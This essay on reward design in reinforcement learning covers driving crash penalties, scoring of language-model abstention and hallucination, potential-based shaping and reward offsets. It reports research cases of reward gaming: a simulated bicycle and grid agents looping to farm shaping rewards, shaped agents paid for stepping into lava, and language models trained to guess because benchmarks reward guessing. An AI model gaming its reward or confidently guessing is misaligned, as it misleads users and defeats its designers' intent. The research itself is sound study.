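The intersection reward would need a crash penalty of around 180,000, instead of 10, to imply a risk tolerance of about 2,000 km per collision, which is roughly that of a drunk teenage driver.

Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that a car trained this way may never learn to drive. In the parked-car example, a beginner that crashes on 60% of its drives averages −50. It correctly learns that staying parked is better, and so gets no more practice. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that, under its own reward, the car tends to wait for the episode to run out if the penalty for straying from the lane is too large. The same reward includes a constant −0.1 to keep the car moving, which lowers the return from waiting but also raises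 the crash risk worth taking.

Knox and colleagues reply that a good starting policy or a penalty that grows during training can avoid the trap. If a crash at first returns only −5, the beginner averages +1 and keeps driving. Once it crashes on 5% of its drives, it averages +5 even at the full −90, so the designer can raise the penalty without making the car stop driving. A penalty fixed at a low level would become too lenient as the car improves. Knox and colleagues regard the full penalty as the true reward and the lower early penalty as a temporary aid to learning. They did not test the scheme, and list a demonstration as future work.

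I think this is the right approach in principle, because the acceptable risk of a crash depends on what people want from a car, even if a learning agent drives badly.

### Driving rewards since the audit

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) surveyed driving rewards again in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. They found that designers still set collision penalties by hand, that the size of a penalty is hard to interpret without the other terms, and that most papers just add the terms up. They found no comprehensive framework for validating a reward function apart from the manual checks of Knox and colleagues, which they consider impractical in a domain as complex as driving. They call for automatic checks and suggest that programs that generate dangerous traffic scenarios could be a first step. They sorted the reward terms by purpose but did not calculate the returns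 of whole drives.

The indifference test is easy to apply to more recent rewards, though the results are rough. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked is worth 0 and we ignore the smaller terms, the accepted risk is 25/35, or 71%, for hitting a vehicle and 25/40, or 62.5%, for hitting a person. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for arriving and −50 for a collision, so the accepted risk is 67% on the same assumptions. The per-step terms in both rewards would change these figures, and a separate safety mechanism can make a car more careful than its reward alone would.

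The risk an agent accepts also depends on whether the attempt continues after a crash. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision, and lets the car drive on afterwards. If a collision ended the attempt, the agent would accept a collision risk of up to 1/1.75, or 57%. But a car that hits something once and still reaches the goal gets 0.25, which is more than the 0 for staying put, so the agent would accept even a certain collision.

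*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) varies risk tolerance to fill its simulated roads with different kinds of drivers. Each car gets a random number between 0 and 1 that scales its penalty for hitting another vehicle. If the number is 0.5 or more, such a collision also ends the car's run. Two cars with 0.49 and 0.51 have almost the same penalty, but only the second loses all its later rewards when it hits another vehicle.

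### When a language model may decline to answer

A language model faces a similar choice when it isn't sure of an answer. Declining is the safe outcome B, a correct answer is C and a wrong one is A. Suppose the scores are +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −k for a wrong answer. A model with a chance q of being right expects

q − k(1 − q) = (1 + k)q − k

from answering, so answering pays when q is above k/(1 + k). With k = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with k = 9 it is 90%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests k = 1 for homework help and k = 100 for medical diagnosis, where the model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

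Adding the same number to all three scores changes nothing, because each question gets exactly one score. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 have the same 50% threshold as 1, 0 and −1. Raising only the score for declining, from 0 to a, moves the threshold to

(a + k)/(1 + k).

A designer can therefore get the same threshold by penalizing errors or by rewarding "I don't know". Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, use this equivalence to avoid huge penalties. For a threshold t, the original scores are 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. They replace these with 1, 2t − 1 and −1. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer scores −1 instead of −9, and declining scores 0.8 instead of 0.

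### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual scoring encourages hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements. Most tests give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Here k is 0, so the threshold is 0, and a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. They asked one model for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

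Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading guide may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. A model that never guesses will therefore score lower on these tests than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests reward guessing.

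They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions, along with the penalty t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1, and 90% means 9. For 75% the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3. Some exams for people also deduct marks for errors, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Without a stated target, the model isn't told how much risk the examiner wants it to take, and no single policy is best for every hidden penalty.

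Training experiments show that models respond to this incentive. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct to answer factual questions using retrieved documents. Before training, the model answered 43.5% of the questions wrongly. When declining scored −1, the same as a wrong answer, the trained model answered 60.3% correctly and 39.5% wrongly, and almost never declined. When declining scored 0, it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% wrongly, and declined the other 24%. That is about four fewer correct answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions.

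### Changing only the score for declining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, fixed the score at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the score for declining to answer. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The results are percentages of all questions.

| Score for declining | Implied threshold | Granite, 2B: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen, 4B: correct / wrong / declined |
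|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

Both models declined more as the threshold rose, but Granite declined too often. When declining scored 0, it answered 21% of the questions and got 71% of those right, for an average score of 0.43 per answer. When declining scored 0.3, it declined every question, although it would have scored higher by continuing to answer that 21%. Declining everything was therefore a failure of training, not the best strategy under the reward. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

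In a similar comparison, Wei and colleagues trained models with scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for declining. The models declined 15.4%, 24% and 33.7% of the time, and gave wrong answers 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8% of the time. They conclude that 0 is best, but they judged the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which also gives declining 0 points. If declining earns half a point in the evaluation too, the model trained with 0.5 scores higher than the one trained with 0, at 51.6 against 49.2. The right score depends on how much a wrong answer harms the people who use the model, which an experiment like this can't determine.

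The reward also has no effect on an option that the model never tries. On open-ended mathematics problems, Jha and colleagues' Granite model declined to answer 0.03% of the time before training. After reinforcement learning with a score of −0.25 for declining, it declined 0% of the time, and 34% of its answers were wrong. When they first taught it to say "I don't know" on questions it had got wrong, reinforcement learning with the same score led it to decline 81.2% of the time.

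### When training loses the threshold

GRPO, the training algorithm that both studies used, causes part of the trouble. It samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that in a group of eight samples, the model answers wrongly six times and declines twice. Declining then gets +1.73 and a wrong answer −0.58, whether the penalty for being wrong is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty affects these values only if the group also includes a correct answer.

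*KARL* (2026) found that groups with only wrong answers and refusals make up most of the groups that affect how a model learns to decline. In these groups, scoring refusals any higher than wrong answers pushes the model towards declining, which can end in a collapse like Granite's. One remedy is to adjust the score for declining during training. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this by using the sampled answers to gauge the model's confidence, but it beat fixed scores on only 17 of 31 datasets.

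The lost penalty matters most when one model has to follow different thresholds. Wu and colleagues put a randomly chosen threshold in each prompt and set the penalty to match, but their model declined to answer about equally often whatever the threshold. They had more success when the model stated its confidence p and a rule then decided whether to answer. The reward is 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. A model with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.49 if it reports 70% and 0.45 if it reports 90%, because reporting its true confidence earns the highest average reward.

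*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traced the earlier failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation and removed that step. Without it, the penalty for a 90% target is much larger than those for other targets and can destabilise training. The method therefore scales down all three scores for high targets gradually as training goes on. This does not change the threshold, because all three scores are multiplied by the same positive number.

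As the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model went from declining about 19% of questions to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The gap was largest on questions that test memory for facts, since a threshold in the reward can't make up for a model misjudging its own chance of being right. On SimpleQA-Verified, even a 30-billion-parameter model missed its targets by an average of 37 percentage points, because it kept answering questions about facts it didn't know.

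A reward can also imply more caution than training produces. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 1 for expressing uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. The implied confidence threshold for answering is 100%, so a model could get full marks by declining every question. After training, Qwen3-8B declined only 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA and 27.5% of the hard science questions in GPQA. According to the paper, the easiest way to raise the reward with the least change in the model's behaviour is to keep the confident, correct answers and replace the doubtful ones.

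## Potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers often want to add rewards that guide an agent during training without changing what it should end up doing. An offset is a poor tool for this, because it changes the value of long episodes relative to short ones. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

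F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Researchers call the practice of adding guiding rewards shaping, and this form of it potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved that it leaves the set of best policies unchanged, even if the designer's potentials are badly wrong.

### Why the added rewards cancel

Suppose an agent moves through four states, s₀ to s₃. With discounting, the three added rewards are

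γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) by arriving in s₁ and loses the same amount by leaving it, and likewise for s₂. Only the first and last potentials remain, so the sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Over T steps it is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't choose where it starts, so every plan's return changes by the same amount.

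Shaping adds a constant to the return, even though the shaping reward varies from step to step. It therefore changes neither the agent's choices between gambles nor the risk tolerance implied by those choices.

The same cancellation works from any later state. Klassen (2016) shows in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the value of every action in state s falls by Φ(s), whatever policy the agent follows afterwards. If two actions are worth 12 and 11 and the potential is 5, their shaped values are 7 and 6. A policy that was nearly as good as the best one therefore remains so, by the same margin.

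### The bicycle that went in circles

The best-known failure of shaping dates from 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because each lap earned reward for the part that headed towards the goal and lost none for the rest.

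Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal after the last. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. The direct route from the first position has a return of −3 + 100 = 97. If each forward move also earns a bonus of 3, it nets +2, while a backward move still gives −1. The direct route then has a return of 106, but each detour of one step back and one step forward adds 1, so the agent does best by going back and forth forever.

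He turns the bonus into potential-based shaping by giving the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. Moving forward still adds 3 to the reward, but moving back now subtracts 3. A detour therefore totals 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the shaping. The direct route is still worth 106, and the shaping adds 9 to every route from the first position to the goal.

A good potential is an estimate of the return the agent can expect from each state under the original rewards. Ng and colleagues used distances and subgoals to make such estimates. One of their test worlds is a grid where each step gives a reward of −1, and a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. Since the agent advances about 0.8 squares each time it tries to move towards the goal, they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Away from the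 edges, the shaped reward then averages 0 for an attempt to move towards the goal and −2 for an attempt to move away. The agent can therefore tell good moves from bad ones without waiting for the episode to end.

### In what sense no other form is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only added reward certain to preserve the best policies when the designer knows nothing about the environment's transition probabilities or original rewards.

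Suppose the task never ends and an added reward totals 0.3 along one route and 0.2 along another from the same state. In some environment, the second route is better by 0.05 under the original rewards, but the added reward makes the first route better by 0.05. To prevent such reversals in every environment, the designer must make the added reward have the same total, K(s), along all routes from a given state s. The added reward for a step from s to s′ must then be K(s) − γK(s′), which is potential-based shaping with Φ = −K.

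Designers usually know something about the environment, though. They may know that an agent on a grid moves only to neighbouring squares, even if they don't know where the walls are. The original proof doesn't cover this case, because it allows for an environment in which the agent can jump from any state to any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) extends the proof and shows that potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition. The extended proof assumes only that when two different states can follow the current one, different actions might lead to them.

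Other additions to the reward can also leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. In the earlier undiscounted choice between two routes to an exit, a living penalty of 0.03 leaves the safe route best if the short one has a 10% chance of ending in the pit, but not if the chance is 5%. A designer who doesn't know that chance can't tell whether the penalty will change the best route.

### An offset is a constant potential

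To get an offset of c from shaping, give every state the same potential k and solve

γk − k = c, so k = c/(γ − 1).

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out this equivalence. With c = −0.1 and γ = 0.9, the potential is 1, and each step adds 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. In a task that never ends, a living penalty is therefore potential-based shaping and can't change the best policy.

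In a task that ends, the sum of the added rewards still contains γ^T Φ(s_T), which depends on when and where the episode stops. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that the potential must be zero at termination for the guarantee to hold in general. The final step then adds only −Φ(s), where s is the state before termination, because the next state's potential is zero.

For the living penalty of 0.1, the final step must add 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 instead of −0.1. The table compares the discounted totals.

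| Episode length | Ordinary penalty of 0.1 per step | Penalty with a final step of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | −0.271 | −1 |
| 10 steps | −0.651 | −1 |
| No end | −1 | −1 |

Finishing in three steps instead of ten reduces the ordinary penalty by 0.38 but leaves the safe version unchanged. The safe version of a constant c therefore adds c on every step except the last, and c/(1 − γ) on the last. This final amount equals the last step's c plus the discounted value of every c that would have followed, so it has the same effect as continuing to add the offset after the episode ends.

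An ordinary living penalty differs from safe shaping at this last step. It has no lump sum, so the agent can avoid the remaining penalties by ending the episode.

Requiring zero potential at terminal states also rules out giving a pit a low potential to discourage falling into it. No later step would cancel that potential, so it would change the pit's terminal value and could change the best policy. In Klassen's bicycle example, the goal can keep its potential of 9 only because every episode ends there and there is no discounting, so the leftover term is always 9.

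### Shaping among other harmless changes

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) classifies changes to a reward function by what they preserve. The table shows three of its results, leaving aside rewards for transitions the agent can never reach.

| What stays the same | Changes that preserve it |
|---|---|
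| The return of every full trajectory | Shaping with a potential of zero at every starting state |
| Preferences between lotteries over full trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
| The best policies in one particular environment | All potential-based shaping, positive scaling and many changes that are safe only in that environment |

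The second row expresses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in terms of rewards. If the potential is k at every starting state, shaping lowers every return by k. The positive multiplier is then the a in aU + b, and −k is the b.

This is consistent with the finding of Bowling and colleagues that preferences determine rewards up to a positive scale factor, because their preferences also cover histories that stop partway, and shaping changes the returns of those histories by different amounts. Skalse and colleagues likewise find that shaping can't preserve every comparison between all possible trajectory fragments, including single steps and empty ones.

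An offset in a task with endings belongs in the third row at best, because whether it is safe depends on the environment.

The classification also includes a change that moves reward between the possible results of one action without altering the action's average reward. This gives a risk-neutral agent no reason to choose differently, but it might affect a decision-maker who judges each result against a reference point. Shaping could affect that decision-maker too.

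### Potentials that change over time

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential Φ can change during training without changing the best policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the conditions for this. The shaping reward for the step at time t is γ times the new state's potential at time t + 1, minus the old state's potential at time t. The agent therefore gains the same potential when it arrives in a state as it gives up when it leaves, so the terms still cancel.

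Time-dependent potentials also explain why an offset is harmless when every episode has the same length. Suppose each episode lasts 100 steps, with no discounting, and the potential equals the number of steps left. The potential falls by 1 at each step, which gives a living penalty of 1, and reaches zero at the end. If the agent could leave on step 30, the potential would have to drop from 71 to 0 on that step, so the penalty there would be 71 instead of 1.

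The proof may not apply when the potential function changes during training. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later. If a program uses the latest function to recalculate the potential of the state the agent entered, but keeps the old potential for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both restores the potential-based form, but the agent then has to learn from rewards that keep changing, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it does so.

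### Advice about actions

Potentials can depend on the action as well as the state. Each action's value then falls by a different amount, so the agent has to add the potential back before choosing. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9 and have potentials of 3 and 0. Their shaped values are 7 and 9, so the agent would choose the worse action if it didn't add the potentials back.

In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues used such potentials to turn any advice, such as an expert's bonus for certain moves, into shaping. Their method learns the potential from the advice while the agent trains. They argued that the agent could skip the correction if the potential started at zero.

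Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in this argument. From time t onwards, the added rewards sum to minus the potential at time t, so the agent must add back the current potential, which by then is no longer zero. Harutyunyan co-wrote the correction.

They tested this on a two-by-two grid, with bad advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the original method did not converge to the best policy, and more exploration did not help. Adding back the current potential fixed this. But when they switched to good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice kept pushing the learned potential further below zero, so the correction discouraged the recommended actions more than the earlier shaping had encouraged them.

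Behboudian and colleagues then left the rewards alone and used the advice to bias the agent's choice of actions, with a weight that shrank to zero. This worked with both good and bad advice. In the small grid, however, they made the bias fade ten times as fast for bad advice, and a designer usually doesn't know beforehand whether the advice is good.

### Curiosity bonuses that the agent repays

Other methods deal with intrinsic motivation, which gives an agent bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states. These can also act as survival bonuses, so the agent may earn more reward by seeking novelty than by finishing its task.

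Bahrpeyma describes three remedies that Grant Forbes and colleagues published in 2024 and 2025. The first subtracts all the agent's bonuses from its reward at the end of the episode, and the second can spread the subtraction over earlier steps. The amount subtracted has to be larger than the bonus to make up for discounting. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 requires subtracting 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, if the subtraction comes three steps later. The discounted bonuses and subtractions then add up to zero, so collecting more bonuses can't make a policy better. Both methods require episodes that end, and the amount subtracted at a given step can't depend on what the agent does later.

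The third method requires neither. It uses the agent's own value estimates to reduce a bonus that would make an inferior action look best, and to raise one that would make a good action look worse. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires long exploration, the method kept the benefit of the bonuses, while the earlier corrections did no better than training without them. The guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy, which is hard to ensure with a neural network.

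### The offset hidden inside shaping

All these guarantees concern the policy an agent should end up with. They don't ensure that it gets there, and shaping can itself introduce something like an offset along the way. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, split the reward for an ordinary step into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′).

The first part rewards progress. The second is a small bonus or penalty that the agent gets even if it stands still. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of −1, an agent that stands still gains 0.01 per step. With a potential of +10, it loses 0.1 per step, and it still loses about 0.05 if it moves to a state with a potential of 10.05. So a positive potential penalises small improvements, and a negative one can reward slightly bad moves.

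Over a whole episode these amounts cancel, but when an algorithm learns from a few steps at a time, its early estimates don't reflect this. Müller and Kudenko therefore add a constant to the potential of every state except terminal ones, which shifts the reward of each ordinary step by an amount b. They choose b so that steps that make progress look better than the agent's initial estimates and all other steps look worse. The initial estimates matter because shaping is equivalent to changing them, which Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

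The shift does not change which policy is best, but in one experiment it determined whether agents found that policy within 250,000 steps. The agents started from three different initial estimates on a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. For each estimate, only the matching shift led to the best policy in that time.

The shift also changes the reward for ending an episode. In a version of the grid where each step gave a reward of −1, the b that matched initial estimates of zero was +1. With γ = 0.95, this lowers the potential of every non-terminal state by 20 and so adds 20 to the reward for any step that ends the episode. The method also set the potential to zero when an episode ran out of time, so timeouts received the extra 20 too. In some runs the agent quickly learned the best route, while in others it kept returning to a place where time had once run out.

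When an episode ends at a time limit, Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead keep the usual potential in the last state. This is correct if the algorithm bootstraps from that state, because the estimated value of continuing already includes the later shaping. If the algorithm treats the time limit as termination, the potential there must be zero.

Müller and Kudenko found similar effects with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car loses 1 per step until it climbs out of a valley, agents with a shift of 0 or +1 solved the task reliably. The best results came from +1, which cancels the penalty on ordinary steps. In CartPole, where each step earns 1, agents with a shift of zero or below learned faster than agents without shaping, but those with a positive shift hardly balanced the pole.

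A likely reason for the CartPole failure is the large reward added at the end of each episode. At γ = 0.99, a shift of +1 per step adds 100 to the reward for dropping the pole. The shift doesn't make dropping the pole any better in the long run, because an agent that keeps balancing gains the same discounted total from it, partly during the episode and the rest when the episode ends. But an untrained agent drops the pole within a few steps, so it receives the added 100 long before it has learned the value of balancing.

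### Learning to cross a line of lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured these effects in 160 training runs on small grids, with ten runs for each combination of task, view and reward. They registered the main comparisons and statistical tests before running them. An agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through a single gap in a line of wall or lava, and the gap's position changed between episodes. The agent had no memory, and its view covered only 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 squares. Reaching the goal earned a reward of up to 1, depending on speed. Touching lava ended the episode with a reward of 0.

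They compared four rewards:

- The original reward, without shaping.
- A straight-line potential, equal to minus the distance to the goal as a share of the distance from the start. It ignores walls and lava.
- A shortest-path potential, calculated in the same way from the length of the shortest route through the gap.
- A progress bonus, which pays for getting closer in a straight line but charges nothing for moving away.

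The table gives results for the lava task. The learning score is the success rate, from 0 to 1, averaged over all of training. Early deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps.

| Added reward | Learning score, 7×7 view | Learning score, 5×5 view | Early deaths, 7×7 view | Early deaths, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 22.5% | 18.7% |
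| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Progress bonus | 0.00 | – | 7.7% | – |

None of the 20 runs with the progress bonus (ten with lava and ten with a wall) learned its task. Like the bicycle, these agents went in loops. Moving back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118 each time. Repeated forever at γ = 0.99, this is worth about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. These agents also had the lowest early death rate, so judging the reward by deaths alone would have been misleading.

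The shortest-path potential helped because it led agents to the gap. In five unshaped runs with the larger view, deaths became rare after about 100,000 steps. Most later failures were timeouts, and in 88% of those the agent never crossed the line. The shortest-path potential clearly improved on no shaping with the smaller view, but the improvement was only just statistically significant with the larger one. The straight-line potential made no clear difference to the learning score with either view.

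Shaping could also do harm. In the wall task with the smaller view, all ten agents without shaping learned to reach the goal, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential never did and circled until time ran out. The small bonus for standing still looked like the cause, because episodes that timed out earned between 2.5 and 2.8 in undiscounted reward, compared with about 2.1 for episodes that reached the goal.

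To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised every non-terminal potential by 1, which turned the bonus into a penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned, so the bonus can't be the whole explanation. The change also added a penalty of about 0.92 to the final step into the goal, which nearly cancelled the 0.94 reward for arriving in 20 steps.

### Why a safe reward can pay for stepping into lava

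The early deaths happen partly because the potential must be zero when an episode ends. Both distance potentials are negative everywhere except at the goal, and lava also ends the episode. An agent that steps into lava therefore moves from a negative potential to zero and gets a positive reward. When the agent is halfway to the goal by straight-line distance, stepping into lava adds 0.5, while the best possible step towards the goal adds about 0.12.

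This doesn't make dying the best policy. The potential at the start is −1, so the added rewards have a discounted total of 1 in any episode that ends in lava or at the goal. An agent that dies still misses the reward for reaching the goal. But an untrained agent has rarely received that reward, while the reward for stepping into lava is immediate.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 in squares next to the lava, to keep the agent away from them. Early deaths with the larger view were 56.3%, about the same as without this change. The same rule helps explain why the change failed, because a lower potential next to the lava discourages the agent from entering those squares but also raises the reward for the fatal step from 0.5 to about 0.62.

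The zero terminal potential can't explain why the straight-line potential led to so many more deaths than the shortest-path one, since both reward the step into lava. The straight-line potential probably also draws agents up to the lava where there is no gap. Khabibullaev and Dandekar label the death figures exploratory because they were not among the registered tests. Their software also rescaled rewards during training, so the theory applies only approximately.

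Raising all non-terminal potentials by 1 would test the explanation, because the shaping reward for stepping into lava halfway to the goal would then be −0.5 instead of +0.5. They tried this change only in the wall task, where there is no lava. It would also weaken the reward for reaching the goal, since adding a constant to the potential changes the reward for the last step by the same amount however the episode ends. In a simulation, early deaths mostly waste time, but a robot learning in the real world may be destroyed before it learns the best policy, even though shaping leaves that policy unchanged.

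## How offsets and baselines affect the course of learning

An offset doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends or has a fixed number of steps. It can still affect how fast an agent finds that policy, or whether it does at all. The reasons differ between algorithms that learn values and algorithms that adjust a policy directly.

### An offset as a starting estimate

Value-based algorithms estimate each action's value and usually pick the action with the highest estimate. The simplest test is a two-armed bandit, where the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, called arms. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 and arm B gives a reward of 2. Both estimates start at 0, the chosen arm's estimate moves halfway towards each reward received, and the agent happens to try A first.

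| Offset | Reward from A | New estimate of A | Estimate of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | B |
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| +2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | A |

With an offset of −2, A pays less than its starting estimate and the agent switches to B, which now pays 0. B's estimate stays at 0, so the agent keeps choosing B, the better arm. In the other two cases, A pays more than its starting estimate, so the agent never tries B.

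Agents normally take occasional random actions to avoid this trap, but a positive offset makes it harder to escape. With an offset of +10, A's estimate settles near 11. B then needs four random tries before its estimate overtakes A's, rising to 6, 9, 10.5 and then 11.25.

Only the differences between estimates affect the choice, so an offset of −2 has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and starting both estimates at 2. In a task that never ends, an offset of c is equivalent to lowering every starting estimate by c/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, for example, an offset of −0.5 is equivalent to raising every starting estimate by 50. The equivalence follows from Wiewiora's result on shaping, since an offset is shaping with a constant potential. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to neural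 networks, whose first estimates are usually close to zero.

The first experiments used agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. Such an agent can't try out actions, so it easily overrates those that the recordings don't contain. A positive offset raises the values of the recorded actions, while the estimates for the others stay near zero, so the agent favors the recorded ones. On simulated robots, positive offsets improved two standard algorithms and negative offsets made them worse.

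A negative offset should help agents that explore for themselves. On Mountain Car and four small grid mazes, the DQN algorithm did better with an offset of −0.5 than without one. A curiosity bonus meant to encourage exploration made DQN worse. The bonus starts at about 1 for every state, so at first it works like a positive offset. The bonus helped when Sun and colleagues subtracted a constant so that it was never positive.

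They also trained three value networks on the same experience with offsets of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and picked one at random for each policy update. The method beat TD3, the algorithm they built on, in all five simulated robot tasks. But they have no theory of how large the offset should be.

Müller and Kudenko object that the argument overlooks terminal states. An offset shifts every value by c/(1 − γ) only if the agent receives it forever, and most of these tasks end. The experiments therefore change the task as well as the starting estimates. This does little harm in a maze where only the goal ends the episode, because a living penalty also encourages the agent to reach the goal. But one of the offline tests used Hopper, where a positive offset also rewards survival, which may explain some of the offset's benefit.

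### Large values in tasks that never end

In a task that never ends, an offset doesn't change the best policy, but it can make the values hard to learn. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) shows why with three states in a loop that runs from A to B to C and back to A. Moving from A to B earns 3 and the other moves earn nothing, so the average reward is 1 per step. At γ = 0.8, the values of A, B and C are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. At γ = 0.99, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99.

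Each value contains the same constant, the average reward divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 in the second case. Only the differences between values affect the choice of action, and the largest is about 2. If a neural network's estimates are off by 1%, the error is about 1, or half the largest difference. An offset of 8 would add 800 to every value, and a 1% error would then be about 9.

Estimating the average reward and subtracting it from every reward solves this problem. The three values at γ = 0.99 then become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. An offset raises the average by the same amount as each reward, so the subtraction removes the offset.

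A running average of past rewards works if the agent follows the policy it is evaluating. Otherwise it measures the wrong policy, so Naik and colleagues learn the average from the errors in the value estimates:

δ = r − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here R̄ is the estimated average reward. A positive δ means the step went better than estimated, so the algorithm slightly raises both V(s) and R̄.

They tested this with Q-learning, a standard value-based algorithm, on a task where the agent decides which jobs to admit to a set of servers. The table shows the size of the learned values.

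| Discount factor | Ordinary rewards | Average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 268 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434 | 0.51 |

The value at a discount factor of 0.99 implies an average reward of about 2.7 per step, so the value at 0.999 should be around 2,700. The ordinary algorithm's estimate had reached only about half of that by the end of training. Adding offsets between −8 and +8 to the rewards greatly changed how ordinary Q-learning behaved, but had little effect on the version with centred rewards.

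In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) ran much larger tests, on 15 simulated robot tasks and six Atari games. They removed the endings from the usual versions of these tasks, so an offset can't change the best policy. In some of the robot tasks, a robot that falls receives a penalty of 10, returns to its starting position and carries on.

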